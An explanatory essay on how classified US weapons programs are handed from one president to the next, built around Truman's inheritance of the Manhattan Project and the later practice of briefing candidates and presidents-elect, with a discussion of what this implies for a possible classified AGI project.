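# How secret US weapons programs pass from one president to the next, and what this implies for a classified AGI project

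## What has to be handed over, and when

A US president who takes office on 20 January inherits secret programs along with the public business of government. A secret strategic program is a classified effort to build or use a weapon or capability that could change the balance of power between states. The best-known example is the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. These programs often outlast the president who started them, so a new president can become responsible for one they may never have heard of.

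Secrecy rules keep the number of people who know about a program as small as possible, but a transfer of power requires adding a new president and new senior officials to that group. The constitutional calendar leaves about eleven weeks to do this.

### Levels, need to know and compartments

The government keeps most of its secrets under an executive order, a directive that a president issues to the executive branch without a vote in Congress. Barack Obama signed the order now in force, *Executive Order 13526*, in 2009. It sets three levels of classification based on how much harm a leak could do to national security: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

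Before seeing anything classified, a person needs an official finding of eligibility (the clearance), a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know", meaning that the person's work requires that particular information. Need to know is the main barrier between programs. For example, an officer with a Top Secret clearance who works on submarines is not entitled to see Top Secret material about satellites.

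For the most sensitive work, officials put classified information in a compartment that only named people may access, whatever their general clearance. The formal version is the special access program, which has stricter access rules and safeguards than its classification level normally requires. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six officials or their principal deputies may create such a program: the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and the heads of the Defense, State, Homeland Security and Energy Departments. They must first find that a statute requires the program, or that the threat to the information is exceptional and the ordinary rules are not enough.

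The Pentagon organizes its special access programs in tiers. Under *DoD Directive 5205.07* (2024), an "umbrella" groups related programs, with compartments inside it and sub-compartments below those, and officials must limit access to the minimum number of people necessary. *DoD Instruction 5205.11* (2024) also requires that someone who already has access to the program nominate each new person. Newcomers who do not know that a program exists cannot ask to join it, so they depend on an insider to nominate them.

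Programs also differ in whether the government admits they exist. It keeps only the details of an acknowledged program secret, but it hides even the existence of an unacknowledged one. The Federation of American Scientists cites Timber Wind, a project to build a nuclear-powered rocket, as a past example of an unacknowledged program. A waived program is an unacknowledged one for which the secretary of defense has cut back the usual reporting to Congress.

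All this rests mainly on an executive order, which the next president can rewrite. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) traces the president's authority over secrets to the constitutional role of commander in chief, as the Supreme Court described it in 1988, though the court has never directly decided how far Congress may limit that authority. The study also quotes a 1997 commission's finding that over the previous fifty years a new classification order had followed nearly every change of party in the White House. Presidents have since replaced the order less consistently. Donald Trump did not replace Obama's order in his first term, and Joe Biden had not done so by early 2023.

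### Restricted Data

Information about nuclear weapons is the main exception to classification by executive order, as Lauren Harper noted in September 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*. Congress set the rules for this information in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which moved atomic energy from the Army to a civilian commission. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security Classification of Information*, the Act also carried the Manhattan Project's strict controls into peacetime law. It called the protected information "Restricted Data".

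The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), covers all data on designing, manufacturing or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on using that material to produce energy. It excludes data that officials have declassified or moved to another category.

Ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, and an official may classify it only if the government owns it, controls it, or produced it or had it produced. By contrast, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data counts as classified until the Department of Energy has reviewed it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that this doctrine is usually called "born secret" because the information is classified from the moment of its creation, even if a student works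 it out alone from library books. For such private work, the current regulation also requires the secretary or deputy secretary of energy to decide in writing whether it is Restricted Data, and they may not delegate the decision.

Under the "born secret" doctrine, information about nuclear weapons design is classified from the moment it is created. The best-known test of the doctrine came in 1979, when the writer Howard Morland used interviews and public material to write an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The Department of Energy sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop publication, and a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction. The government dropped the case later that year, after a newspaper had published similar material, so no higher court ruled on whether the doctrine is constitutional. The doctrine remains law, and a new president cannot repeal it by executive order.

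### Who knows, and who may not

The president may see any secret and decide who else sees it. This power is broad, though its limits are partly untested. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Permit Access to National Security Information* (2017) concludes that, more likely than not, a president may disclose classified information even to agents of a foreign government when that serves the national interest. Sharing secrets with an elected successor is a much more modest use of this power.

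Under the White House order, the head of a department briefs the national security advisor, the president's chief aide on defense and foreign policy, on the department's special access programs only "upon request". An advisor can therefore have the right to know about every program without knowing about them all. The request may cover all of the department's programs at once, so an advisor who asks for the full list should get it.

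Below the president, the people who know about a program usually include the secretary and deputy secretary of the department that runs it, a few officials whose posts give them access to all such programs, the program's manager and staff, some military planners, and engineers and managers at the contractors that do much of the building. In Congress, members of the defense committees may normally learn of special access programs. Under *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, only the chair and the senior minority member of each committee receive the withheld details of a waived program. The Federation of American Scientists counts eight such legislators.

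Most of the staff and contractors keep their jobs when the presidency changes hands, as do some holdovers, officials who served under the outgoing president and stay on under the new one. So on inauguration day, the new president has not chosen most of the people who know a program best.

A vice president may not know about a secret weapons program. The 2009 order lets the vice president classify information at any level but gives no right to be told about every program, and the president can deny the vice president access to a compartment. Harry Truman knew almost nothing about the atomic bomb when he succeeded Franklin Roosevelt in April 1945.

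A senator running for president may know of some programs from committee work, but being a candidate does not give anyone a need to know. Winning the election does not immediately do so either. The Pentagon requires that anyone new to a special access program will help carry it out or oversee it, and a president-elect does neither before taking office. Access before the inauguration therefore depends on whether the sitting president is willing to grant it.

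The president-elect's future staff need a further approval. Either the deputy secretary of defense or the director of the Pentagon's central office for special access programs must approve access for people at the White House and for political appointees elsewhere in the executive branch. This approval is still required, but the process has become somewhat lighter. ClearanceJobs' *Pentagon removes screening questionnaire on special access program* (2021) reported that Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks dropped a five-question pre-screening form, on which any "yes" had led to further inquiry, for Senate-confirmed appointees, senior White House officials, members of Congress and certain committee staff.

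### The calendar and the division of power

The transition runs from election day to noon on 20 January, when one presidential term ends and the next begins under the Twentieth Amendment. Election day is the Tuesday after the first Monday in November, so the transition lasts between 73 and 79 days.

| Election day | Inauguration | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 1952 | 20 January 1953 | 77 |
| 7 November 2028 | 20 January 2029 | 74 |

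Dwight Eisenhower won the 1952 election and took over from Truman while the United States was at war in Korea and had just tested its first hydrogen device. A handover is certain after the 2028 election, whichever party wins, because the Constitution bars Trump from being elected a third time.

Not all of the 74 days are usable. In most years the result is clear within days of the election, and the outgoing administration starts work with the winner. A disputed result can use up several weeks. The Electoral College, which formally chooses the president, votes in mid-December, and Congress counts its votes on 6 January, two weeks before the inauguration.

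Throughout the transition, the outgoing president keeps every power of the office, including the power to command the armed forces, order the use of nuclear weapons, start or cancel a secret program, and decide who may know about it. The president-elect has none of these powers, though the Presidential Transition Act gives the incoming team offices, money and help from the agencies. For example, a president-elect who learns on 1 December of a weapons test set for 10 January can ask the president to postpone it, but cannot stop it if the president refuses.

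Command passes to the new president at noon on 20 January, with no period when both presidents hold it. The former president no longer has automatic access to classified information. An agency may waive the need-to-know rule for former presidents, but it must first determine in writing that access is consistent with national security. A new president can therefore still arrange to get a predecessor's advice on a program, but asking is simpler before the handover, while the two still have a reason to meet.

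### Five steps of a handover

Passing on a secret program takes five pieces of work, roughly in this order:

1. Telling the successor. Somebody has to inform the president-elect that the program exists, what it can do and what is about to happen in it. The outgoing president controls when this happens and how much the president-elect hears.
2. Handling decisions that fall due. Tests, deployments and operations run on their own schedules, and some come up for decision between the election and the inauguration, or within days of it.
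3. Passing on standing orders. A president's orders to the armed forces normally stay in force until a later president changes them. The gravest example is predelegation, a president's advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated emergencies without a fresh order. A new president who has not heard of such an order leaves it in place without having decided to.
4. Keeping, changing or ending the program. This choice belongs to the new president alone, who often has to rely on the advice of people who built the program.
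5. Checking compliance. The new president needs some way to find out whether the people inside the program are doing what he or she ordered. Secrecy makes this harder, because few outsiders can look.

### AGI and the comparison with the bomb

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. A classified AGI project is a secret effort to build or run AGI that the government directs or controls. A company that merely keeps its research private does not have one, however advanced its models are. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

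People compare such a project with the atomic bomb mainly because of the stakes. A state that had AGI before its rivals might gain a large military and economic lead, as the United States did for a few years after 1945, and rivals would have strong reason to steal or sabotage the work. An article in War on the Rocks (2025) extends the comparison to present-day companies, arguing that laboratories working toward AGI resemble private nuclear facilities more than drug firms and cannot defend themselves alone against a foreign intelligence service. This is a reason to guard the laboratories, but it doesn't settle whether the government should run them.

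Official policy has moved toward guarding frontier models, the most capable AI models. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, treated advanced AI as a matter of national security while promising to keep working closely with industry. *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that a presidential memo from the same month told agencies to deepen their partnerships with AI companies and to protect frontier models and their data centers from foreign adversaries. Both measures describe a partnership with private firms, which falls short of a Manhattan Project.

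Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, treat the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classifying AI research. But they hold that Congress would have to grant the authority, and that such a rule would be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts seldom allow. The existing Act may already reach some models. Zhang and Henderson argue that if a model's published weights contain nuclear weapons information that users can retrieve, the weights might be born secret. Their argument covers only nuclear information and extends a 1979 injunction that binds no other court. AI has no general counterpart to Restricted Data, so the secrecy of a classified AGI project would rest mainly on executive order and special access rules, which the president who takes office in January 2029 could change on the first day.

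## An unplanned handover: Truman and the atomic bomb in 1945

Franklin Roosevelt died on 12 April 1945, and Vice President Harry Truman took the oath of office the same evening. Truman had no transition period and could not consult his predecessor. Less than four months later, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Truman learned most of what he knew about the Manhattan Project from Secretary of War Henry Stimson and General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who ran it. Both men's papers are now public, so historians can trace fairly closely what Truman heard and when.

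### What Truman knew before April 1945

Truman had come across the project as a senator, while leading a committee that investigated war spending. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he noticed millions of dollars going to something labeled only "Expediting Production". Groves's accounts list this as one of the two budget headings used to fund the bomb.

In June 1943 a member of the committee's staff wrote to the War Department about a plant at Pasco, in Washington State. This was Hanford, which would make plutonium for the bomb. Stimson telephoned Truman on 17 June. Michael Stoff's *Manhattan Project* (1991), a documentary history, prints the transcript. Stimson said the plant was part of "a very important secret development" and that only two or three people in the world knew about it. Truman told him "you won't have to say another word to me", but explained that his staff had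 written because they had heard that machinery was leaving an unused plant in Minneapolis for Pasco and could not see why. Stimson answered that the purpose was "unique", and Truman dropped the matter.

Stimson understated how many people knew. Roosevelt had set up a policy group on atomic energy that included Vice President Henry Wallace, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, and the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. To keep the project secret while Congress approved the money, Roosevelt had also agreed to let seven congressional leaders, who did not include Truman, be told its general purpose.

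Truman learned nothing more when he replaced Wallace as vice president on 20 January 1945. Wallace had been told about the bomb as a member of the policy group, but nobody followed that precedent with Truman in the 82 days before Roosevelt died. Stimson (1947), in *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb*, wrote that Truman became president knowing only what he had known as a senator who accepted that the matter was secret.

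Roosevelt had discussed the bomb with Stimson over lunch on 15 March. Stimson told him that some people wanted the few who controlled the project to keep controlling it in secret after the war, while others wanted international control with open science. He said that the president had to settle this before the first bomb fell, and that a public statement had to be ready. Roosevelt agreed, but he died four weeks later. Truman had to rely on Roosevelt's advisers to learn what Roosevelt had wanted.

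### From 12 April to 25 April

Truman held a cabinet meeting immediately after he was sworn in. According to an excerpt from the book *American Arsenal* posted in 2015, Stimson waited for the others to leave and then told Truman that a project was under way to develop an explosive of almost unbelievable power.

Stimson did not press the subject again for twelve days. On 24 April he wrote to Truman to ask for a talk "as soon as possible on a highly secret matter" (*Letter from Henry Stimson to Truman*, 1945, reproduced by PBS). He said he had held back because of the pressure Truman was under, but did not want to wait any longer because the matter affected foreign relations. He did not mention that the weapon might be ready in about three months.

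They met the next day. Groves came in by a back door so that reporters would not see him, according to William Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. Truman had two papers to absorb in a meeting that lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves recalled more than a decade later that the president kept interrupting the reading of the longer one and complained that he didn't like to read papers. Stimson replied that they could not make it more concise, because "This is a big project."

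The historian Alex Wellerstein quotes this exchange in *The Most Awful Responsibility :: Documents*, a companion to his 2025 book on Truman and the bomb. He finds it hard to imagine anyone taking in so much new material so quickly. Truman was gracious about having been shut out. According to Stimson's diary entry for that day, which Slavin quotes in *When the president said yes to the bomb*, Truman said he now understood perfectly why Stimson had refused to tell him more in 1943.

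### The two papers

*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, describes nearly the whole project in 23 pages. It explains how the plants separated uranium and made plutonium, where they were, how many people worked in them, the security rules, and how the United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium. Spending had reached about $1.5 billion by the end of March. Groves was relieved that Truman showed no concern about the money.

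The paper also set out the plan of operations for the project's two bomb designs. In the "gun" type, a cannon inside the bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, and together they are enough to explode. Groves expected the first gun-type bomb about 1 August, without a test, and a second before the end of the year. In the "implosion" type, ordinary explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium until it is dense enough to explode. This type needed a test, planned for early July, after which Groves hoped to drop a bomb every ten days from late August. The target, he wrote, "is and was always expected to be Japan." The Army had already trained and equipped a special air group, and its first elements were about to leave for their overseas base.

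In a later section on foreign activities, Groves reported that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb in the war and that Japan had no prospect of building one. Stimson later said that the fear of Germany getting the bomb first had been a main reason for the project. That reason no longer applied by April 1945, but Groves did not ask whether this changed anything.

Stimson's three-page *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945) opened by describing "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history" and warning that a single bomb could wipe out a city. It then argued that the danger would grow. The United States could not keep its monopoly, because scientists in many countries already knew parts of the process and would find cheaper methods. Smaller nations, or even groups, might eventually build such weapons in secret and use them without warning, and "modern civilization might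 be completely destroyed." Any system of control would need inspection rights that no country had yet contemplated, so whether to share the weapon, and on what terms, became a central question of foreign policy.

| | Groves's paper | Stimson's paper |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 23 pages | 3 pages |
| Main subject | How the project worked and when bombs would be ready | What the bomb would do to the world after the war |
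| Use against Japan | Treated as settled, with dates and an air group | Not discussed |
| Kind of target in Japan | Not discussed | Not discussed |
| Postwar control | The United States should keep its lead | Open, and urgent |
| Next step | A committee of advisers | The same committee |

A reader of both papers would conclude that international control was a problem waiting for the president and that the bombing of Japan was already being handled by others. Neither man asked Truman whether he wanted to use the bomb or what it should be used on, though the committee of officers and scientists who would choose the cities first met only two days later. The papers did describe one outside limit on his freedom. Under an agreement that Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had signed at Quebec in 1943, neither country could use the weapon against a third without the other's consent.

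### The Interim Committee

The briefing took place 103 days before the bombing of Hiroshima. Its first result was the committee that both papers had proposed, which became known as the Interim Committee because it was to serve only until Congress could set up a permanent body. The idea came from George Harrison, an insurance executive who worked for Stimson on atomic matters. Stimson chose the members with Truman's approval and chaired the committee himself, with Harrison as his deputy.

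At least four of the committee's eight members (Stimson, Harrison, Bush and Conant) had already helped run the project. The others included senior Navy and State Department officials and Truman's personal representative, James Byrnes, a private citizen whom Truman made secretary of state in July. A panel of four physicists advised the committee. All four had held important positions in the project from its early days, and one of them, Robert Oppenheimer, directed the Los Alamos laboratory, where the bomb was being built. The members and advisers were among the best-informed people in the country about the bomb, and most of them had spent years trying to make it work.

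The decisive meeting took place on 31 May. In *Four Days in May*, Sean Malloy (2009) reconstructs it from the minutes and participants' recollections. The morning went mostly on postwar questions, including what to tell the Soviet Union. Over lunch, some participants discussed whether to demonstrate the bomb to the Japanese without attacking anyone. Oppenheimer and Groves thought that only an attack on real buildings would impress the Japanese. In the afternoon Stimson concluded, and the others agreed, that the attack should come without warning and that the best target, as Conant suggested, would be "a vital war plant" with many workers and their houses close around it.

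The committee formally recommended this on 1 June. Stimson later gave its reasons for rejecting a demonstration or a detailed warning: the bomb might fail to go off, the United States had very few, and a dud after a public warning would encourage Japan to fight on. These were serious reasons, but the discussion was about how to use the bomb. Malloy finds no evidence that any senior American official ever considered whether to use it. Stimson likewise wrote that between 1941 and 1945 he never heard the president or any other responsible member of the government suggest that they should not use atomic energy in war. The committee also had no expert on Japan, and Oppenheimer later admitted, "We didn't know beans about the military situation in Japan."

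Stimson took the recommendations to Truman on 6 June. He said he wanted to hold the Air Force to precision bombing because he did not want the United States to get "the reputation of outdoing Hitler in atrocities". He also worried that the Air Force might leave Japan so thoroughly bombed that the new weapon "would not have a fair background to show its strength". The two wishes are hard to reconcile, and Malloy calls Stimson's attitude seemingly schizophrenic.

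Some people inside the project objected. On 12 June Arthur Compton, one of the four physicists on the panel, forwarded to Stimson a report by scientists at the University of Chicago. The scientists opposed a surprise attack and wanted the bomb demonstrated in a desert or on a barren island. The panel answered four days later that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. On 27 June Ralph Bard, the Navy's member of the Interim Committee, changed his mind and asked that Japan be warned.

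These objections went to Stimson and his staff, who also managed the project, and it is unclear how many reached the president. The historian Gar Alperovitz cites evidence that Bard made his case to Truman in person, but Barton Bernstein notes that Bard later denied it and that the White House appointment logs support his denial. In July the physicist Leo Szilard gathered about 68 signatures on a petition addressed to Truman, who by then was on his way to Europe and never saw it.

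### Kyoto

Meanwhile, a Target Committee of officers and scientists was choosing the cities. It first met on 27 April and looked for "large urban areas" at least three miles across. By 28 May it had settled on Kyoto, Hiroshima and Niigata. It favored Kyoto partly because the members thought people in an intellectual center would be "better able to appreciate the significance of the weapon". They also agreed to aim at the middle of the chosen city and ignore the industrial areas, which were small and scattered around the edges.

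Stimson had a different idea of how to use the bomb. On 16 May he had told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply "as far as possible" to any new weapon. On 29 May Marshall told Stimson that the first target might be purely military, such as a large naval installation, and that the United States should warn people to leave any manufacturing areas it planned to attack after that. The next morning Stimson called in Groves and asked for the target list. Groves tried to avoid handing it over, saying he wanted to discuss it with Marshall first. By Groves's later account, Stimson replied, "On this matter I am the kingpin," and made him send for it.

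Stimson struck out Kyoto, Japan's former capital. In this case, a note Groves wrote straight after the meeting supports at least part of his memory. In it he reported that Stimson and Marshall "did not approve the three targets we had selected, particularly Kyoto". Malloy takes this to suggest that the two men objected to more than Kyoto, but Hiroshima and Niigata stayed on the final list.

Groves attended the Interim Committee's meeting the following day. He heard Stimson and Conant speak as if the crew would aim at a war plant, and he apparently did not tell them that the Target Committee had already decided otherwise. In August the crews chose their own aiming points to do the most damage to the city as a whole. So even Stimson, the cabinet member in charge of the project, probably misunderstood what the bomb would hit, and Truman got most of his information from him.

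### Potsdam and the order of 25 July

Truman was at Potsdam, outside Berlin, to meet Churchill and Joseph Stalin when the project tested its plutonium bomb in New Mexico on 16 July. Harrison cabled Stimson the news, disguised as a medical report. The telegram, *The Acting Chairman of the Interim Committee (Harrison) to the Secretary* (1945), begins "Operated on this morning". Groves's full account, *The Commanding General, Manhattan District Project (Groves) to the Secretary of War*, arrived on 21 July and put the explosion at 15,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT or more. In April Groves had forecast 4,000 to 6,000 tons for this design. Stimson found the president "tremendously pepped up".

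On 24 July Stimson showed Truman a telegram with the dates when bombs "of tested type" would be ready in the Pacific, about 6 August for the first and about 24 August for the second. Truman said this was just what he wanted and gave him his cue for the Potsdam Declaration, the public demand for Japan's surrender issued two days later. But "tested type" meant only the plutonium design. The telegram did not mention the untested uranium bomb, which would be ready at nearly the same time. Truman had read or heard about both designs in April, in a few paragraphs of a long paper that scheduled the first plutonium bomb for weeks after the first uranium one. Wellerstein doubts Truman understood that two bombs would fall within days of each other.

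The two men also discussed Kyoto for the last time. In his diary, Stimson treated it as a question of strategy, because destroying the city would cause such bitterness that Japan might turn to the Soviet Union after the war. Truman agreed emphatically. In his journal the next day, Truman (1945) described the conversation differently. He wrote that he had told Stimson to aim the bomb at "military objectives and soldiers and sailors" and to spare women and children. He added that the United States could not drop it on the old capital or the new one, Kyoto or Tokyo, and that the target would be "a purely military one".

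The order to attack is also dated 25 July. Burr's documents show how it came about. Air Force commanders apparently did not want to be responsible for the first atomic attack on a city without formal authority, so they asked Marshall for it. Groves drafted the order in Washington, and Stimson and Marshall approved it at Potsdam. General Thomas Handy, who was acting for Marshall at home, signed it and sent it to General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the strategic air forces. Spaatz was to drop the first bomb on Hiroshima, Kokura, Niigata or Nagasaki as soon as the weather allowed after about 3 August. Further bombs were to be dropped on the listed cities "as soon as made ready by the project staff", without a new order.

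Truman did not sign this order or any other for the use of the bomb. Malloy thinks someone almost certainly discussed the order with him. Wellerstein is less sure. He said in an interview with William Thomas, *Q&A* (2026), that he had seen no evidence from the time that Truman even saw it. In his view, Stimson and Marshall would not necessarily have thought the president wanted or needed to see it.

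On 30 July Stimson sent Truman an urgent message asking him to approve a statement for the press. Truman replied by hand: "Release when ready but not sooner than August 2". The Truman Library publishes the exchange as *Stimson July 30, 1945 Memorandum and Truman's Response*. Truman was approving the release of the statement, but people sometimes mistake his reply for the missing order. Atomic Tourism's *Atomic Snapshots* (2021), for example, calls it in effect the authorization to bomb Hiroshima. The history site Not Even Past observes that the reply is probably the closest he came, at least in writing, to a positive decision about the first use of the bomb.

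### Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the order of 10 August

The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August and killed at least 70,000 people at once. On 8 August Stimson briefed Truman on the scale of the destruction, and the president spoke of his terrible responsibility. The next day a crew carrying the plutonium bomb could not attack Kokura and went on to Nagasaki, where at least 39,000 people died immediately. The order of 25 July already covered this attack. Bernstein and Martin Sherwin have argued that leaders in Washington could have avoided it if they had kept control of the timing instead of leaving it to Groves. Robert Maddox replies that the second bomb was necessary because Japanese hardliners would otherwise have explained away the first.

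On 10 August Groves told Marshall in a memo that the next plutonium core was ahead of schedule and that the Air Force could use it within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom: "It is not to be released over Japan without express authority from the President." That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Wallace, now secretary of commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman did so because he found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and did not like the idea of killing "all those kids".

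It is not clear exactly when Marshall wrote his note or what he and Truman discussed beforehand, but its effect was to require the president's approval for any atomic bomb dropped after 10 August. Under the July order, atomic bombing would have continued until someone stopped it.

### Did Truman decide?

Groves always maintained that Truman had merely let the project run. The Next Big Idea Club's *What You May Not Know About Truman*, quoting Wellerstein, says Groves described the president's role as "one of noninterference", a decision not to upset the existing plans. Around 1963, Groves told a television crew that recent writers imagined a "formal paper" in which the president ordered the bomb dropped on a certain place after a certain date, but that this was "not the way it was done."

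Groves is an unreliable witness without corroboration. He was speaking long after the events, he had just reworked the story for his memoirs, and he liked to make himself important. For example, he later tried to take credit for halting the bombing, although documents from August 1945 show him hurrying the next bomb forward. But he is right about the missing order, since no such paper has turned up among the declassified records. Historians with better evidence than his memory have reached much the same view. Bernstein finds that Truman "never questioned" the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision one "not to override previous plans".

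Truman said that the decision to use the bomb was his. In a speech he wrote for journalists in December 1945, he called it "the most terrible decision a man ever had to make" and said he made it at Potsdam. In a later note, transcribed by the Truman Library, he says that he proposed giving Japan a chance to surrender after the test and that the bombs fell because Japan refused. The National Security Archive's *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office* (2017) comments that he claimed more responsibility than the record supports. Before he reached Potsdam, he had gone along with the plan of Stimson, Groves and others to use the bomb as soon as it was ready.

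Alperovitz and Sherwin argue, more convincingly than Truman did, that he made "a real decision" because he chose between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. There is good evidence that he made choices with the bomb in mind. On 21 May he told Joseph Davies, a former ambassador to Moscow, that he wanted to put off meeting Stalin until July, when the bomb would have been tested. He timed the Potsdam Declaration to fit the bomb schedule and issued it without a promise that Japan could keep its emperor, which Stimson and others had urged on him as a way to end the war sooner. Whether other choices would have produced a surrender is a separate dispute. Several historians who have studied the intercepted Japanese cables think Tokyo was far from ready to give up.

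The two camps are partly talking about different things. Truman decided what to offer Japan and when, and these decisions affected whether the war would still be going on when the bombs were ready. If it was, the bombs would be dropped under arrangements that he had inherited and never reopened. The documents support both statements, but they give almost no support to the popular picture of a president who weighs the case for and against the bomb and then gives the order.

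Wellerstein goes further, arguing that Truman could not have decided in any full sense because he misunderstood the plan. When Stimson pressed him to spare Kyoto, Truman thought he was choosing between a city and a military base. On this reading, his journal entry of 25 July honestly records what he thought he had settled, and he believed his own announcement on 6 August that Hiroshima was a military base. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* reports the book's claim that Stimson was so determined to save Kyoto that he exaggerated the contrast between the two cities. Publishers Weekly's article *The Most Awful Responsibility* adds that Stimson's notes of his meetings with Truman never record him saying that civilians would be killed, and that a sample announcement officials gave the president named the target as "Nagasaki Naval Base".

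This explains the order of 10 August better than the rival accounts do. A president who had knowingly approved the destruction of cities would have had less reason to recoil two days after he heard the details. But some evidence counts against this explanation. Stimson's April paper said that one bomb could destroy a whole city. He brought Truman the committee's recommendations on 6 June, and the committee's wording was open about the workers' houses. Byrnes, Truman's personal representative, had sat on the committee and may have told him more than the surviving papers show. Bernstein and Richard Frank, among others, have read the journal entry as a sign that Truman either did not grasp the bomb's power or was deceiving himself, and self-deception would fit the evidence nearly as well as ignorance.

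Wellerstein accepts that he is interpreting fragments and does not expect to settle the question. His claim that the second bomb surprised Truman has the weakest support, because it rests mainly on one ambiguous telegram and the absence of any record that someone explained it. A more modest version of his argument seems safe, which is that no surviving document shows anyone telling Truman plainly, before 6 August, that the plan was to hit the center of a city and then continue with more bombs.

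### A briefing from the program's managers

Stimson and Groves did not set out to deceive Truman on 25 April. Stimson had asked for the meeting, and his paper gave the president a grave warning. They described the project as it looked to the people running it, and told him about the matters they found difficult, which were the postwar world for Stimson and plutonium and uranium supplies for Groves. They had long regarded the use of the bomb as settled, so they did not present it to him as an open question.

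By then the plan was far along and hard to change. The Air Force had picked its base on the Pacific island of Tinian in February, and the crews had trained. Anyone who wanted something different had to propose an amendment to the existing plan, and even Stimson, a determined secretary of war, needed several attempts to get Kyoto off the target list. Truman could have asked for a review of the whole plan, but he had known about the bomb for less than two weeks. He would have had to think of a question that none of his advisers was asking, and then rely on the same advisers to answer it.

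Truman also had no second source to check what he heard. Groves kept the aiming points from Stimson, Stimson assured Truman that they agreed about the target, and nobody was in a position to catch the mistake as it was passed up to the president. Secrecy made this worse. Under Roosevelt, Groves had taken back each written report after the president had seen it, so that only one set of the papers existed. That was sound security, but it left the White House with no file for a new president or his staff to consult.

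Roosevelt's sudden death explains only the thirteen days that Truman waited for a proper briefing. Truman then had 103 days before Hiroshima, longer than any modern transition, and could have stopped the bombing on any of them with a sentence like the one Marshall wrote on 10 August. But neither briefing paper included an explicit statement that the bombs would be dropped unless he intervened. In 1952, Truman began briefings for presidential candidates so that his successors would not start out as uninformed as he had.

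## Briefing candidates and presidents-elect

In the summer of 1952, Truman told the CIA to brief both presidential nominees, Eisenhower and the Democrat Adlai Stevenson. On 21 November, after Eisenhower had won, Truman told a training course at the agency how little he had known when he took office, and said he wanted his successor to carry on "as if no election had ever taken place". Later presidents kept up the practice and added to it, mostly by custom. Nominees now get briefings on foreign affairs, the winner reads the president's daily intelligence report, and intelligence chiefs explain secret operations to the winner before or after the inauguration.

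The first offer to brief presidential candidates nearly failed. John Helgerson, a former senior CIA officer who led the team that briefed Bill Clinton after the 1992 election, describes it in *Truman and Eisenhower*. In August 1952, Truman invited both nominees to lunch with his cabinet and a CIA briefing. Eisenhower declined because he did not want to look close to the administration he was running against, but he agreed to weekly CIA reports on the understanding that they would not limit what he could say about foreign policy. Truman wrote back by hand that Eisenhower had "made a bad mistake". Eisenhower was still willing to be briefed by a career intelligence officer rather than Truman's cabinet, and he received four briefings before the election, two of them on his campaign train.

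### What a nominee hears

The sitting president decides whether to offer briefings, and each nominee decides whether to accept. Barry Goldwater declined in 1964, saying through an assistant that he already had all the information he needed (Helgerson 2012, *Getting to Know the President*, the CIA's history of the briefings). Trump said in August 2024 that he would decline too, because people would accuse him of leaking.

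The director of national intelligence, who oversees all the intelligence agencies, now runs the process. The fourth edition of Helgerson's *Getting to Know the President* describes the rules that James Clapper, then the director, proposed in June 2016 and the White House approved within a week. Clapper also decided that career officers would give the briefings, so that nobody could suspect a political appointee of lobbying to keep a job. If one nominee asked for a briefing on an extra subject, Clapper would offer it to the other. Nominees qualified for the briefings by being candidates and did not need a security clearance.

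Equal treatment of candidates took time to develop. Hatch (2004) notes in *Presidential Transition 2001*, written for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, that Eisenhower's briefings in 1952 included intercepts but Stevenson's did not. The explanation Hatch cites is that Stevenson had no experience with such sensitive material.

The briefings cover foreign developments. A packet in 1952 held 20 or more items, each a paragraph or two on one country, and the conclusions of one or two longer studies. In 2016 the briefers chose eight subjects: Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Iraq and Syria, terrorism, cyber threats, and weapons of mass destruction. Obama asked them to add foreign spying. Trump's first session lasted two and a half hours and did not get through the list.

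Briefers leave out American policy and operations. In 1952, Eisenhower said he missed the "G-3 information", the Army's term for military operations. Jimmy Carter's campaign met the same limit in August 1976, when a fight over a tree in the zone between the two Koreas raised fears of war. Reporters wanted to know Carter's position, so his adviser Stuart Eizenstat asked the CIA about the status of American forces. The analyst said he could discuss only foreign developments and suggested calling President Ford's national security advisor. Eizenstat replied that Carter did not want to get entangled with the White House. Under the same rules, a nominee today may be told a good deal about North Korea's missiles without learning anything about a secret American weapon.

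### What a president-elect adds

After the election, the winner normally receives the President's Daily Brief, a short and highly classified report that the intelligence agencies prepare for the president each day. Ford set a precedent in 1976 by letting Carter see the exact brief that Ford was about to read each morning. The CIA faxed it to Carter's hometown of Plains, Georgia, where an officer handed it to him at eight o'clock.

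The sitting president has to approve the briefings, and can do so before anyone has officially recognized a winner. On 30 November 2000, while the result in Florida was still in dispute, Clinton's chief of staff announced that George W. Bush could have the briefings. They began on 5 December, a week before the Supreme Court settled the election.

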